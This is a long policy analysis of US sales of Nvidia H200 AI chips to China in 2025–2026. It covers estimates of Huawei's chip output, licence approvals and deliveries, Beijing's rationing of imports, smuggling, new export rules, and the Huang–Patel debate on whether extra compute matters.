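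Epoch AI's more recent estimate is higher than most of these. It thinks that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make about 1.5 million in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's own output in 2026 would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's comes to just under 4% of it. Epoch AI divides Huawei's chips by the source of their memory:

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
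|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These figures are awkward for some opponents of sales. In December 2025 McGuire tested his argument with what he called "very aggressive" assumptions, including 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which Epoch AI now considers the likely number. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output also grew. He calculated that even on those assumptions Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

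The Institute for Progress also used lower estimates of Huawei's 2026 output, ranging from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, while Epoch AI's figure works out to about 230,000. With Epoch AI's numbers for both companies, the advantage in the October model without exports or smuggling falls from 31 to about 21. This still assumes that other Chinese designers add 50% to Huawei's output, which may be too low. China Money Network expected a domestic supply of 3.5 million chips in 2026. If all of those were as powerful as Huawei's average chip, the advantage would be about 13. In the invented example, China would then make about 8 units, still much closer to 3 than to 40.

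Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a much lower estimate, putting Huawei's 750,000 newest chips at less than 1% of its American competitors' computing capacity. This doesn't really conflict with Epoch AI's figure, because it leaves out Huawei's other chips and compares the newest ones with the whole American industry instead of Nvidia alone.

### Borrowed dies and missing memory

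Some of Huawei's output relies on foreign parts, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do. In 2023 and 2024 Huawei illicitly obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs if every die worked. IFP reported in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The institute thought it possible that China had not yet made these chips in volume.

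SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the stock of TSMC dies would run out within nine months, but that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them by the end of 2025. IFP was more pessimistic about SMIC, citing estimates that only 5% to 20% of the dies for Ascend chips worked, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. Huawei seems to have taken the problem seriously, because it gave the Ascend 950 two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the 910C, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

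Memory is probably the tighter limit. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. The 910Cs that depend on it account for more than a third of Huawei's computing power for the year, so Huawei will have to replace that output before its total can grow. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

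Even the current supply of Chinese HBM is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source. Epoch AI expects 240,000 Huawei chips to use Chinese HBM, and without those chips Huawei's computing power for 2026 would be about 14% lower.

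Prices also point to a shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the 950PR's price has reportedly risen by about 20% because of strong demand, and observers expected the planned 750,000 units to be too few. Huawei can still gain market share. In June 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales of Chinese AI servers as Nvidia retreated.

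### Competition for memory and packaging

The H200 uses HBM3e, the same type of memory as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and TSMC makes and packages both with similar processes. When memory or manufacturing capacity is scarce, chips for China compete with American orders. In the example where China makes 3 units, if the 25 exported units come out of the American total instead of extra production, the United States has 75 units and China has 28. The American advantage is then 2.7 times instead of 3.6 times.

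The loss can be larger than the number of chips sent abroad, because the same parts produce more compute in a newer chip. An H200 contains six stacks of memory and a Blackwell chip eight. Six million stacks are enough for a million H200s or 750,000 Blackwells, and the Blackwells would do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic in FP8. (Some stacks hold more than others, so this is a rough guide.)

The institute thinks Nvidia probably earns more per wafer from Blackwells than from H200s, so it would divert only part of its capacity to H200s to keep a foothold in China. Nvidia could also sell H200s it has already made, which would not reduce the supply of chips for future orders.

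The January rule should prevent the inelastic scenarios, which are the worst cases, because Nvidia can't truthfully make the required certification if parts are so scarce that exports delay American orders. But the rule protects only customers who will use the chips inside the United States, not allied countries or American companies buying for data centres abroad. It also explicitly protects foundry capacity but not memory, so a memory shortage matters under the rule only if it delays an American order. It may be hard to prove that an export caused a particular delay.

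### An older chip, and a ban that may suit Beijing

Officials who defend the sales emphasise that Blackwell has superseded the H200, as AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes. This argument has become stronger since the decision because Nvidia has begun producing Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips of the H200's generation. The institute found that developers had kept using recent chip generations to train leading models for about four years on average.

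Chinese developers would compare the H200 with the other chips they could buy. Epoch AI puts the arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, at half that of an H100 or H200. Huawei had planned to release the Ascend 960, its first chip to beat the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 the company brought the training version forward by three quarters, which would mean early 2027. Huawei also admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

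Other supporters of access think a ban helps Beijing by making Chinese companies buy Chinese chips, which Beijing already wants them to do. Seven months before the H200 decision, *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that the American government was hastening China's rise instead of slowing it. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* points out that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago, and finds the results of the controls increasingly hard to defend.

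ITIF supports allied limits on chipmaking equipment, which it considers a far better way to slow China than broad bans on chips. Restricting equipment while selling chips is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that chip sales would hold Huawei back. If the equipment controls work, China's production stays low, and nearly every imported chip adds to its total supply. ITIF's policy makes more sense as a way for American firms to keep their customers while China slowly catches up than as a way to limit Chinese computing power in the meantime.

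Beijing's behaviour is hard to interpret. McGuire thinks its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, in which case a ban on those chips didn't serve its aims. But the opposing argument could hold even if Beijing doesn't prefer a total ban, since Chinese leaders may want to ration Nvidia's chips instead.

### How many H200s?

A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) called the decision a sharp break in American strategy but argued that the number of chips sold mattered more than the permission itself. Selling China millions of H200s could upend the AI race. If Washington instead released them slowly and used each shipment as leverage, as it had with chips for the Middle East, Nvidia might gain market share in China while the United States kept its overall advantage.

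Epoch AI's figures show how much the effect depends on the number of chips sold. Counting an H200 as one H100, Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If Nvidia makes the exported chips in addition to its other output and they displace none of Huawei's, adding 500,000 H200s to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to about 17. Adding two million, slightly fewer than AI Frontiers says Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, lowers it to 8, and McGuire's scenario of three million lowers it to 6. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Nvidia delivered few H200s to China in 2026, so the larger numbers remain hypothetical.

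## The H200 in 2026: many licences, few deliveries, tighter rules

Between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved the sale of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. If each counts as one Nvidia H100, they have about as much computing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. But Beijing let only a small number into the mainland, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them.

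### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history.

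Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 of these chips in China, and BIS approved 21 applications covering about a quarter of them, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The table shows the approvals listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), with subsidiaries counted under their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
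|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These seven companies account for 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers. Seven of the nine entries are exactly 75,000, so BIS probably set a standard ceiling on what each seller could send each buyer, without assessing what the buyer needed. ByteDance and Tencent were each approved for 150,000 because they ordered from both sellers. Nvidia had applied on December 19, 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, about six times the 75,000 that BIS approved for that sale.

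The 3.4 million figure is a poor measure of Chinese demand. A seller that expects BIS to cut its request has reason to ask for more than it needs, and several applications may cover the same customer.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. Under the January rule, a seller has to certify that its chips aren't for military use, and BIS evidently accepted that these companies could keep civilian and military work separate. The list doesn't prove BIS wrong, but it makes the approvals awkward for an administration whose defence department suspects the buyers of military ties.

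### How many chips arrived?

BIS's tables from May 11 list the licences as "Approved, not shipped". On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the House committee that "very few shipments" had taken place and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s to enter under Chinese import licences, which Beijing was granting case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

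Sales then rose. Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was briefly out of the job, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25 (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. In August Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for that quarter without counting on any data-centre computing sales to China. The Hopper sales equalled about 2% of that forecast, or roughly $185 million a week. The weaker H20 had brought in about $460 million a week in early 2025, before it needed a licence.

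In late 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. If Nvidia earned $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would cover about 70,000 to 95,000 chips. Their combined computing power would be roughly a tenth of Huawei's expected total for 2026 and less than half a percent of Nvidia's.

Two people quoted in a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

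The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If those chips were the ones Nvidia sold for $2.4 billion, it charged only $4,000 each. The figure is also slightly higher than the number of Nvidia chips BIS could have licensed by May, since at least 300,000 of the 879,868 were AMD's. BIS may have issued more licences over the summer, and Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sales yet. But the two people may also have overestimated the stockpile, so their figure is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

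The 10,000 chips per company fit the revenue figure much better. A Chinese lab can do useful training on 10,000 H200s, but xAI's Colossus had twenty times as many chips of that generation in June 2025.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, as Betz reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing's refusal to approve large imports would be enough to explain the halt, since any more chips Nvidia sent would sit in a warehouse, but pressure in Washington may also have contributed.

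### The debate inside China

Chinese commentators had been arguing about the H200 since Trump approved it. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of state media and commentary close to policymakers, found a case for buying that rests on scarcity. Chinese companies have the engineers and the products, on this view, and a shortage of computing power is what slows them down. The newspaper Securities Times reported that demanding training work still favoured the H100 and H200. In a People's Daily interview from July 2025, the complaint was that the Nvidia chip China could legally buy was too weak to train models with a trillion parameters. (Wang and Delach call that chip the H200, but in July 2025 it was the H20.)

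The opponents' most common example was the H20, which Washington had cut off without warning in April 2025. In December 2025, Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening the rules couldn't repair the damage to trust, because companies would still fear the next interruption. Other writers worried that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those firms needed orders and user feedback. Official media also repeated the suspicion that someone might be able to track foreign chips or shut them down.

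Their remaining objection was to CUDA. The July 2025 People's Daily interview included a warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in and that China had to build its own tools.

That is very close to the American argument for selling, except that Chinese official media give lock-in as a reason not to buy. The worry about crowding out Chinese chipmakers matches the American claim that a ban protects Huawei. So the strategy's targets find it plausible, which is evidence in its favour, but only mild evidence, because state media want companies to buy Chinese chips and so have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

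### Rationing by Beijing

Beijing's policy was somewhere between the two camps' positions. Early in 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, according to Wang and Delach, but on terms so restrictive that the companies hadn't placed orders. Officials were also considering a rule that would tie each H200 order to a purchase of Chinese chips. Washington was also causing delays by early February, because the State Department was pressing for tighter conditions and a security review was holding up licences.

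By July the Chinese limit had apparently shrunk. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and that companies could use them for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. James reports that a further restriction in August required most of each company's American-licensed allowance to stay outside the mainland. James puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips, which doesn't quite match the 75,000 per seller in the BIS tables.

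This is a sensible way to ration imports if the aim is to protect Huawei. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so an H200 used for training takes little business from a Chinese maker, and inference stays reserved for domestic chips. ByteDance can still use chips installed abroad while buying Chinese hardware for its data centres at home.

American supporters of sales expect some of Nvidia's chips to replace Huawei's, but Beijing picks the uses in which they replace as few Huawei chips as possible. If it admits only 200,000 chips and nearly all of them do work that Chinese chips couldn't, they displace almost no Chinese chips, and almost the whole shipment adds to China's computing power. The total is small, but each chip adds more computing power than an average export would.

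Prices give an idea of how tight the rationing was. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which still can't legally go to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The Blackwell server does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic, so sellers were charging roughly 50% more for the same amount of computing than for the H200. Part of that premium presumably compensates sellers for the risk of breaking the law.

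These are one person's figures for an unofficial market, and a worldwide rise in demand for AI chips could explain some of the price increase. But if anywhere near 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the price tripled in mainland China, Chinese import permits had replaced American licences as the main limit on supply.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% before the controls to 50%, and later that it was zero. Nvidia has an obvious interest in showing how much the controls have cost it. Zero can't be literally true of a quarter in which the company sold $2.4 billion of chips to China, but it may have fairly described new data-centre sales in the months when the licences were producing almost none.

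The figures for Chinese makers don't match it either. In July 2026, Li put Chinese chips at just over half of the domestic market, while in August James described them as having cornered it. If Li's figure is right, foreign firms sold the rest, and there are few likely suppliers besides Nvidia and AMD.

Some of the confusion comes from what people count. A share of sales in mainland China leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent or own abroad, and probably most smuggled chips. It may also leave out workstation cards, which companies can use for AI although Nvidia doesn't sell them mainly for data centres.

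Orders for Nvidia's workstation cards suggest that the company has not lost its Chinese customers. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion, nearly fifteen times the value of the Hopper sales. China Money Network had put the orders at more than two million cards. These are orders rather than deliveries, the cards are less powerful, and Beijing could still block them as it did the H20.

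Nvidia's share of the Chinese market also depends on the unit of measurement. If Nvidia sold 85,000 H200s in China in 2026, Huawei sold the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expected it to make, and nobody else sold any, Nvidia would have 5% of the market by number of chips but 9% by computing power. Its share of revenue would probably be higher still, because its chips cost more.

No available figure measures the share of Chinese AI work that runs on American chips, which is what the dispute is about. The American share of a year's sales can collapse while chips bought earlier keep running for years. Li found that Nvidia still dominated the most advanced training, which suggests that its share of the work was falling much more slowly than its share of sales.

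### The November rule on overseas data centres

The 2023 rule covered sales to Chinese companies abroad, but those companies could still rent time on chips that others owned. Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a 132-page rule aimed at this route. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies headquartered in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. These are the more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must now investigate their customers, including whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

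The rule also requires new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these five posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of someone diverting the chips elsewhere. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get the licences. BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual public comment period.

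A Malaysian company might want Blackwell chips for a data centre and plan to rent most of them to a Chinese developer. Under the new rule, the seller needs a licence because of where the data centre is, and both the seller and the data centre must find out who the customers are and who controls them. To hide its involvement, the developer could rent through a locally owned reseller, which would make the checks harder. BIS could still ask questions before the chips arrive, because the seller would need a licence either way.

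The same administration licensed 879,868 chips for Chinese companies and then restricted the data centres they use abroad. The two policies can be consistent, because an overseas data centre may contain Blackwells, which the United States won't sell to China at all. The restriction therefore protects the limit on chip quality. It may also reduce the number of chips Chinese companies can use, since Beijing wanted them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and Washington has now made some of the most likely locations harder to supply.

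The rule is also a rare test of whether rented chips give the United States the leverage that supporters of renting expect. But the new restrictions apply to exports and transfers of chips, so machines already installed may keep serving Chinese customers for some time. In that case the effect would be gradual, like that of a refusal to sell chips, rather than an immediate loss of access.

### Smuggling and the December hearing

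Some chips reach China without a licence. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had gone there through intermediaries and indirect routes. The House committee also alleged that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on firms that might be fronts for smuggling.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He was more careful in writing, claiming that Nvidia hasn't sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them to China or would do so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A customer could still have diverted chips without Nvidia noticing, since a seller can follow the rules and have customers who lie. Investigators hadn't settled whether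 Nvidia should have noticed by early December.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on export controls. It has also developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is probably true. But the same problem affects legal sales, because a company that can't reliably track its products after a sale can't fully guarantee what it certifies about their users under the January rule.

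Huang's statement also briefly makes the case for market access. Huang argues that the world's AI should run on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. By asking for more chips for the United States, Huang concedes that their number is a matter of national interest. But the concession is very small, because American buyers would still have more if they got 51 chips for every 49 that went to China. The January rule's 50% limit on volume is stricter.

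The senators wanted much tighter rules. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's transcript. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had allowed it. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refuses to appear on December 17. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members.

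A new law is less likely to come quickly. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any chip bill it hasn't passed by then. Warren has promised to fight for AI regulation in the next Congress. BIS can act much faster, as it did in November.

### Neither side has had its test

In the simple version of the market-access case, Chinese companies buy from Nvidia once Washington lets them. Judging by the number of chips in the applications and the price of a server in October, the companies behaved roughly as predicted. But they needed Beijing's permission as well as Washington's. A ban does push customers to Huawei, as its opponents say, but in 2026 Beijing steered many of the same customers there after Washington had relaxed the ban.

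Supporters of sales can fairly reply that earlier bans made Beijing cautious. Chinese writers often mention the H20 cut-off of April 2025. But if lost trust is the problem, another round of licences won't restore it soon, especially after a year in which Washington approved sales, delayed them, and then tightened its rules on overseas data centres. The argument supports a stable policy more than the sale of a particular chip.

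The record also raises doubts about the chokepoint case. The Institute for Progress modelled scenarios in which China bought 26% or 45% of Nvidia's planned output. BIS would never have licensed that much, and Beijing wouldn't accept even what BIS did license. Chinese officials were content to leave a few hundred thousand H200s in Hong Kong, which is strange if those chips would do so much for Chinese power.

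Beijing may have held back for several reasons. It may value independence from American suppliers more than faster progress now. It may be holding out for Blackwells, which is how McGuire explained its refusal of the H20. Or it may have felt less need for the H200 because Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad and buy smuggled ones at home. Only the last reason would make Beijing's restraint a poor guide to how much China needs American computing power.

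Defenders of controlled exports can fairly point out that BIS approved only a quarter of what sellers asked for, so its licences could not have allowed the feared flood of chips. The other safeguards have hardly been tested, because few buyers have had enough H200s to rent them out on a large scale. Nobody knows how well buyers would screen remote users or control the model weights that customers trained.

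As for lock-in, a shipment of 10,000 chips is too small to decide which software a company like Alibaba builds on, particularly when it already has years of CUDA code and has to use Chinese chips for much of its inference. Deliveries have also been too small to cause the transfer of computing power that critics feared. The RTX Pro 5500 orders may be a better test of lock-in than the H200, if Beijing lets the cards in.

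The 90-day period in the November rule could help explain why Beijing is keeping out the H200s in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies lose access to chips abroad in early 2027 and Beijing then starts admitting the H200s, it was probably relying on the overseas chips. If Beijing still keeps the H200s out while its developers run short, the case that China puts self-reliance first will be much stronger.

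## The Huang–Patel debate of April 2026: does extra computing power matter?

In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued with Nvidia's chief executive for nearly forty minutes about chip sales to China. Patel said he was undecided and was playing devil's advocate. Huang thought China already had all the compute it needed to do harm, while Patel thought every extra chip would help it do more harm.

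Huang was right that Chinese labs could build models that attack software, but extra chips could still make a difference. Two of his reasons for thinking they wouldn't, China's cheap energy and its clever algorithms, would make each extra chip more useful.

### The argument over Mythos

A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back from public release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Patel said it had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be secure. He asked whether China would threaten American security if it had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

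Huang answered, without giving a figure, that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, which China had in abundance. He said that China made 60% of the world's mainstream chips and had half of the world's AI researchers. He also said that talks between American and Chinese researchers would do more for safety than treating China as an enemy. But most mainstream chips go into products like cars and appliances, and a factory that makes them can't simply switch to AI chips.

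Patel cited estimates that China had about a tenth of America's computing power. He said China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but American labs would do so first, and software companies could use the time to fix flaws in their products. Even after China caught up, he argued, its supply of chips would limit how many copies it could run, and a million copies used for hacking would be more dangerous than a thousand.

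Huang agreed that the United States should always be first and have more compute. But he thought Patel's worry made sense only if China had no compute at all, because China had already passed the threshold for the dangers Patel had in mind. Patel denied that his argument depended on a threshold and said that "any marginal compute is helpful".

### Threshold and marginal views of compute

On the threshold view, a country needs a minimum amount of compute to do a dangerous thing, and any more adds little to the danger. On the marginal view, the danger keeps growing as compute increases. Which view is right depends partly on whether the compute is for running a model or training one.

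For running a model, the marginal view is clearly better. If one copy of a hacking model needs eight chips, going from 8,000 chips to 16,000 raises the number of copies that can run from 1,000 to 2,000, each searching different software for flaws.

Training does have a threshold, but extra chips help a lab reach it sooner. Suppose a certain ability takes a fixed amount of effective compute, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year in both countries, and the United States has r times as much as China, China reaches the same ability later by

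delay in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year (a number chosen only for illustration), g would be 7.5. An eightfold American advantage would then give a lead of about 12 months, a fourfold advantage about 8 and a twofold advantage about 4. Each halving of the advantage would shorten the lead by about four months, whatever the advantage's initial size.

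So Huang could be right that China had enough compute for a model like Mythos, but chip sales could still help China match Mythos's successors sooner.

Patel's version of the marginal view also can't settle the policy, because "any marginal compute is helpful" is as true of ten chips as of a million. Huang objected that the same logic would apply to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity, and asked Patel to accept that any marginal sale helps American industry. Extra chips can help both China and American industry, so the policy depends on how large each effect is. The 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies each received in 2026 equal only about 1% of Huawei's expected computing power for the year. The more than three million chips that sellers applied to send would have equaled nearly four times Huawei's output.

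If the marginal view is right, Chinese models should gain on American ones after a large delivery of chips and fall back after a cut-off. If China has passed every threshold that matters, neither should make much difference, and Chinese labs should have chips to spare.

### Can cheap energy replace chips?

Huang argued that China could make up for older chips by using more of them. He said that AI work divides easily among many chips and that China has enough electricity to link four or ten times as many. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) also describes China's electricity boom as a way to narrow the gap.

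Cheap power does make an inefficient chip less expensive to run. But somebody has to make the chip first. A country's usable compute is roughly

the smaller of (chips × speed per chip) and (power ÷ power needed per unit of speed)

More electricity helps a country only if electricity is what it lacks, and China seems to lack chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026; a different Patel) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of the 56 gigawatts it gives for the United States by the end of 2026. The gap in AI compute seems much larger. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates nine times. The comparison is rough, since many data centres do ordinary computing. Huang also repeated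 the idea that China's data centres stand empty, which Everlyn and colleagues treat as a lazy assumption.

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test because Huawei built it to use China's plentiful energy. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the AI buildings could use, then worked out which chips Huawei probably had available to fill them. They estimated that about 113,000 Ascend chips were in operation, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, yet Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

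Estimates of Huawei's output also count against Huang's argument. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but would need to make several times as many as Nvidia to compensate for their lower quality. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300.

The more chips are linked, the harder it is to keep communication among them fast. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans groups of 8,192, but Somala and Bye consider full-speed links among that many chips impractical, so distant chips will communicate more slowly than close ones. Software can reduce the delay by giving neighbouring chips the tasks that need the most communication, but some delay will remain, so Huang's "gang them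 together" is a partial remedy.

Patel saw that the energy argument is also a reason not to sell. If China has powered buildings without equipment, it can plug in every chip it imports. A country short of power would have to delay installing some of those chips or use them to replace older ones.

Huang made a similar mistake when he said Chinese chips were "essentially Hopper" and that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper chips. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so if Hopper is good enough to train leading models, H200s would be very useful to a Chinese lab that couldn't get enough Huawei chips. He later said Blackwell was 50 times as good as Hopper, mostly because of its design rather than its smaller transistors. The importance of design supports his claim that older factories needn't hold China back, but the 50-fold difference also suggests that Hopper-class chips are far behind.

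### Do better algorithms make chips matter less?

Huang said that transistors improve by about 25% a year, while better algorithms can improve performance tenfold. One of his examples was the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to produce each token. He thought most progress in AI had come from such ideas, and that China's main advantage was therefore its researchers.

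Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) provides good evidence for this. The article, published on a Chinese business site, describes a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese labs. The specialists put China's usable AI compute at an eighth of America's. They calculated that Chinese models should therefore be more than two years behind, but found them only six to eight months behind. They concluded that Chinese labs were getting four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as expected.

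One of the labs' methods, which DeepSeek invented, cuts the memory a model needs for its notes on a conversation by 93%. Notes that took up 40 gigabytes would take up 2.8, so the same chip can serve many more people. The rest of the industry adopted the method within a year.

Multiplying an eighth of the compute by four to seven gives China between half and seven-eighths of America's effective compute. That is probably too high, because the visitors inferred efficiency from how much smaller the gap was than they expected, so anything else that helped Chinese labs would also count as efficiency. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three other kinds of help: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

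Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't make chips less important. A lab that is five times as efficient gets five times as much from each chip it imports. Efficient methods also spread, and American labs can use DeepSeek's published ideas on their own larger stocks of chips. Researchers also need compute to find new methods, and Parrack argues that more compute lets a country run more experiments at once.

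The best counter-argument is that scarcity made the Chinese labs efficient. Huxiu compares them with Toyota, which learned to make better cars with fewer resources and then overtook Detroit. On this view, plentiful Nvidia chips would have made Chinese engineers lazier. That may be true to some extent, but competition between Chinese labs would still reward efficiency, and an engineer with more chips can test more ideas.

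### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the algorithms argument in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. When training becomes cheaper, he wrote, companies spend the savings on training better models, so an efficient Chinese lab is no reason to drop the controls. He expected the most powerful models of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought China could match the United States only if it got that many.

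In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argued that selling the chips would give away the US advantage in chips when it mattered most. China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and he thought AI would probably become extremely powerful within those years.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published a month after the debate, takes the same view. It warns that governments could use AI to repress people on a new scale, and that time to shape the competition with China is limited. According to Huxiu, Anthropic thinks export controls could keep American models 12 to 24 months ahead.

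This case depends heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. If it takes 15 years, China may be making plenty of chips by then, and American firms would have lost sales to a 2026 ban for little benefit. When Patel spoke of a few critical years, Huang asked which years he meant, then said that if those years are critical, the world's AI models should be built on American technology during them.

Huang also complained that the controls gave up a market "all for the benefit of one company". Anthropic does benefit if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, just as Nvidia benefits from selling to them, so both companies have a stake in the policy.

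### Winning at every layer

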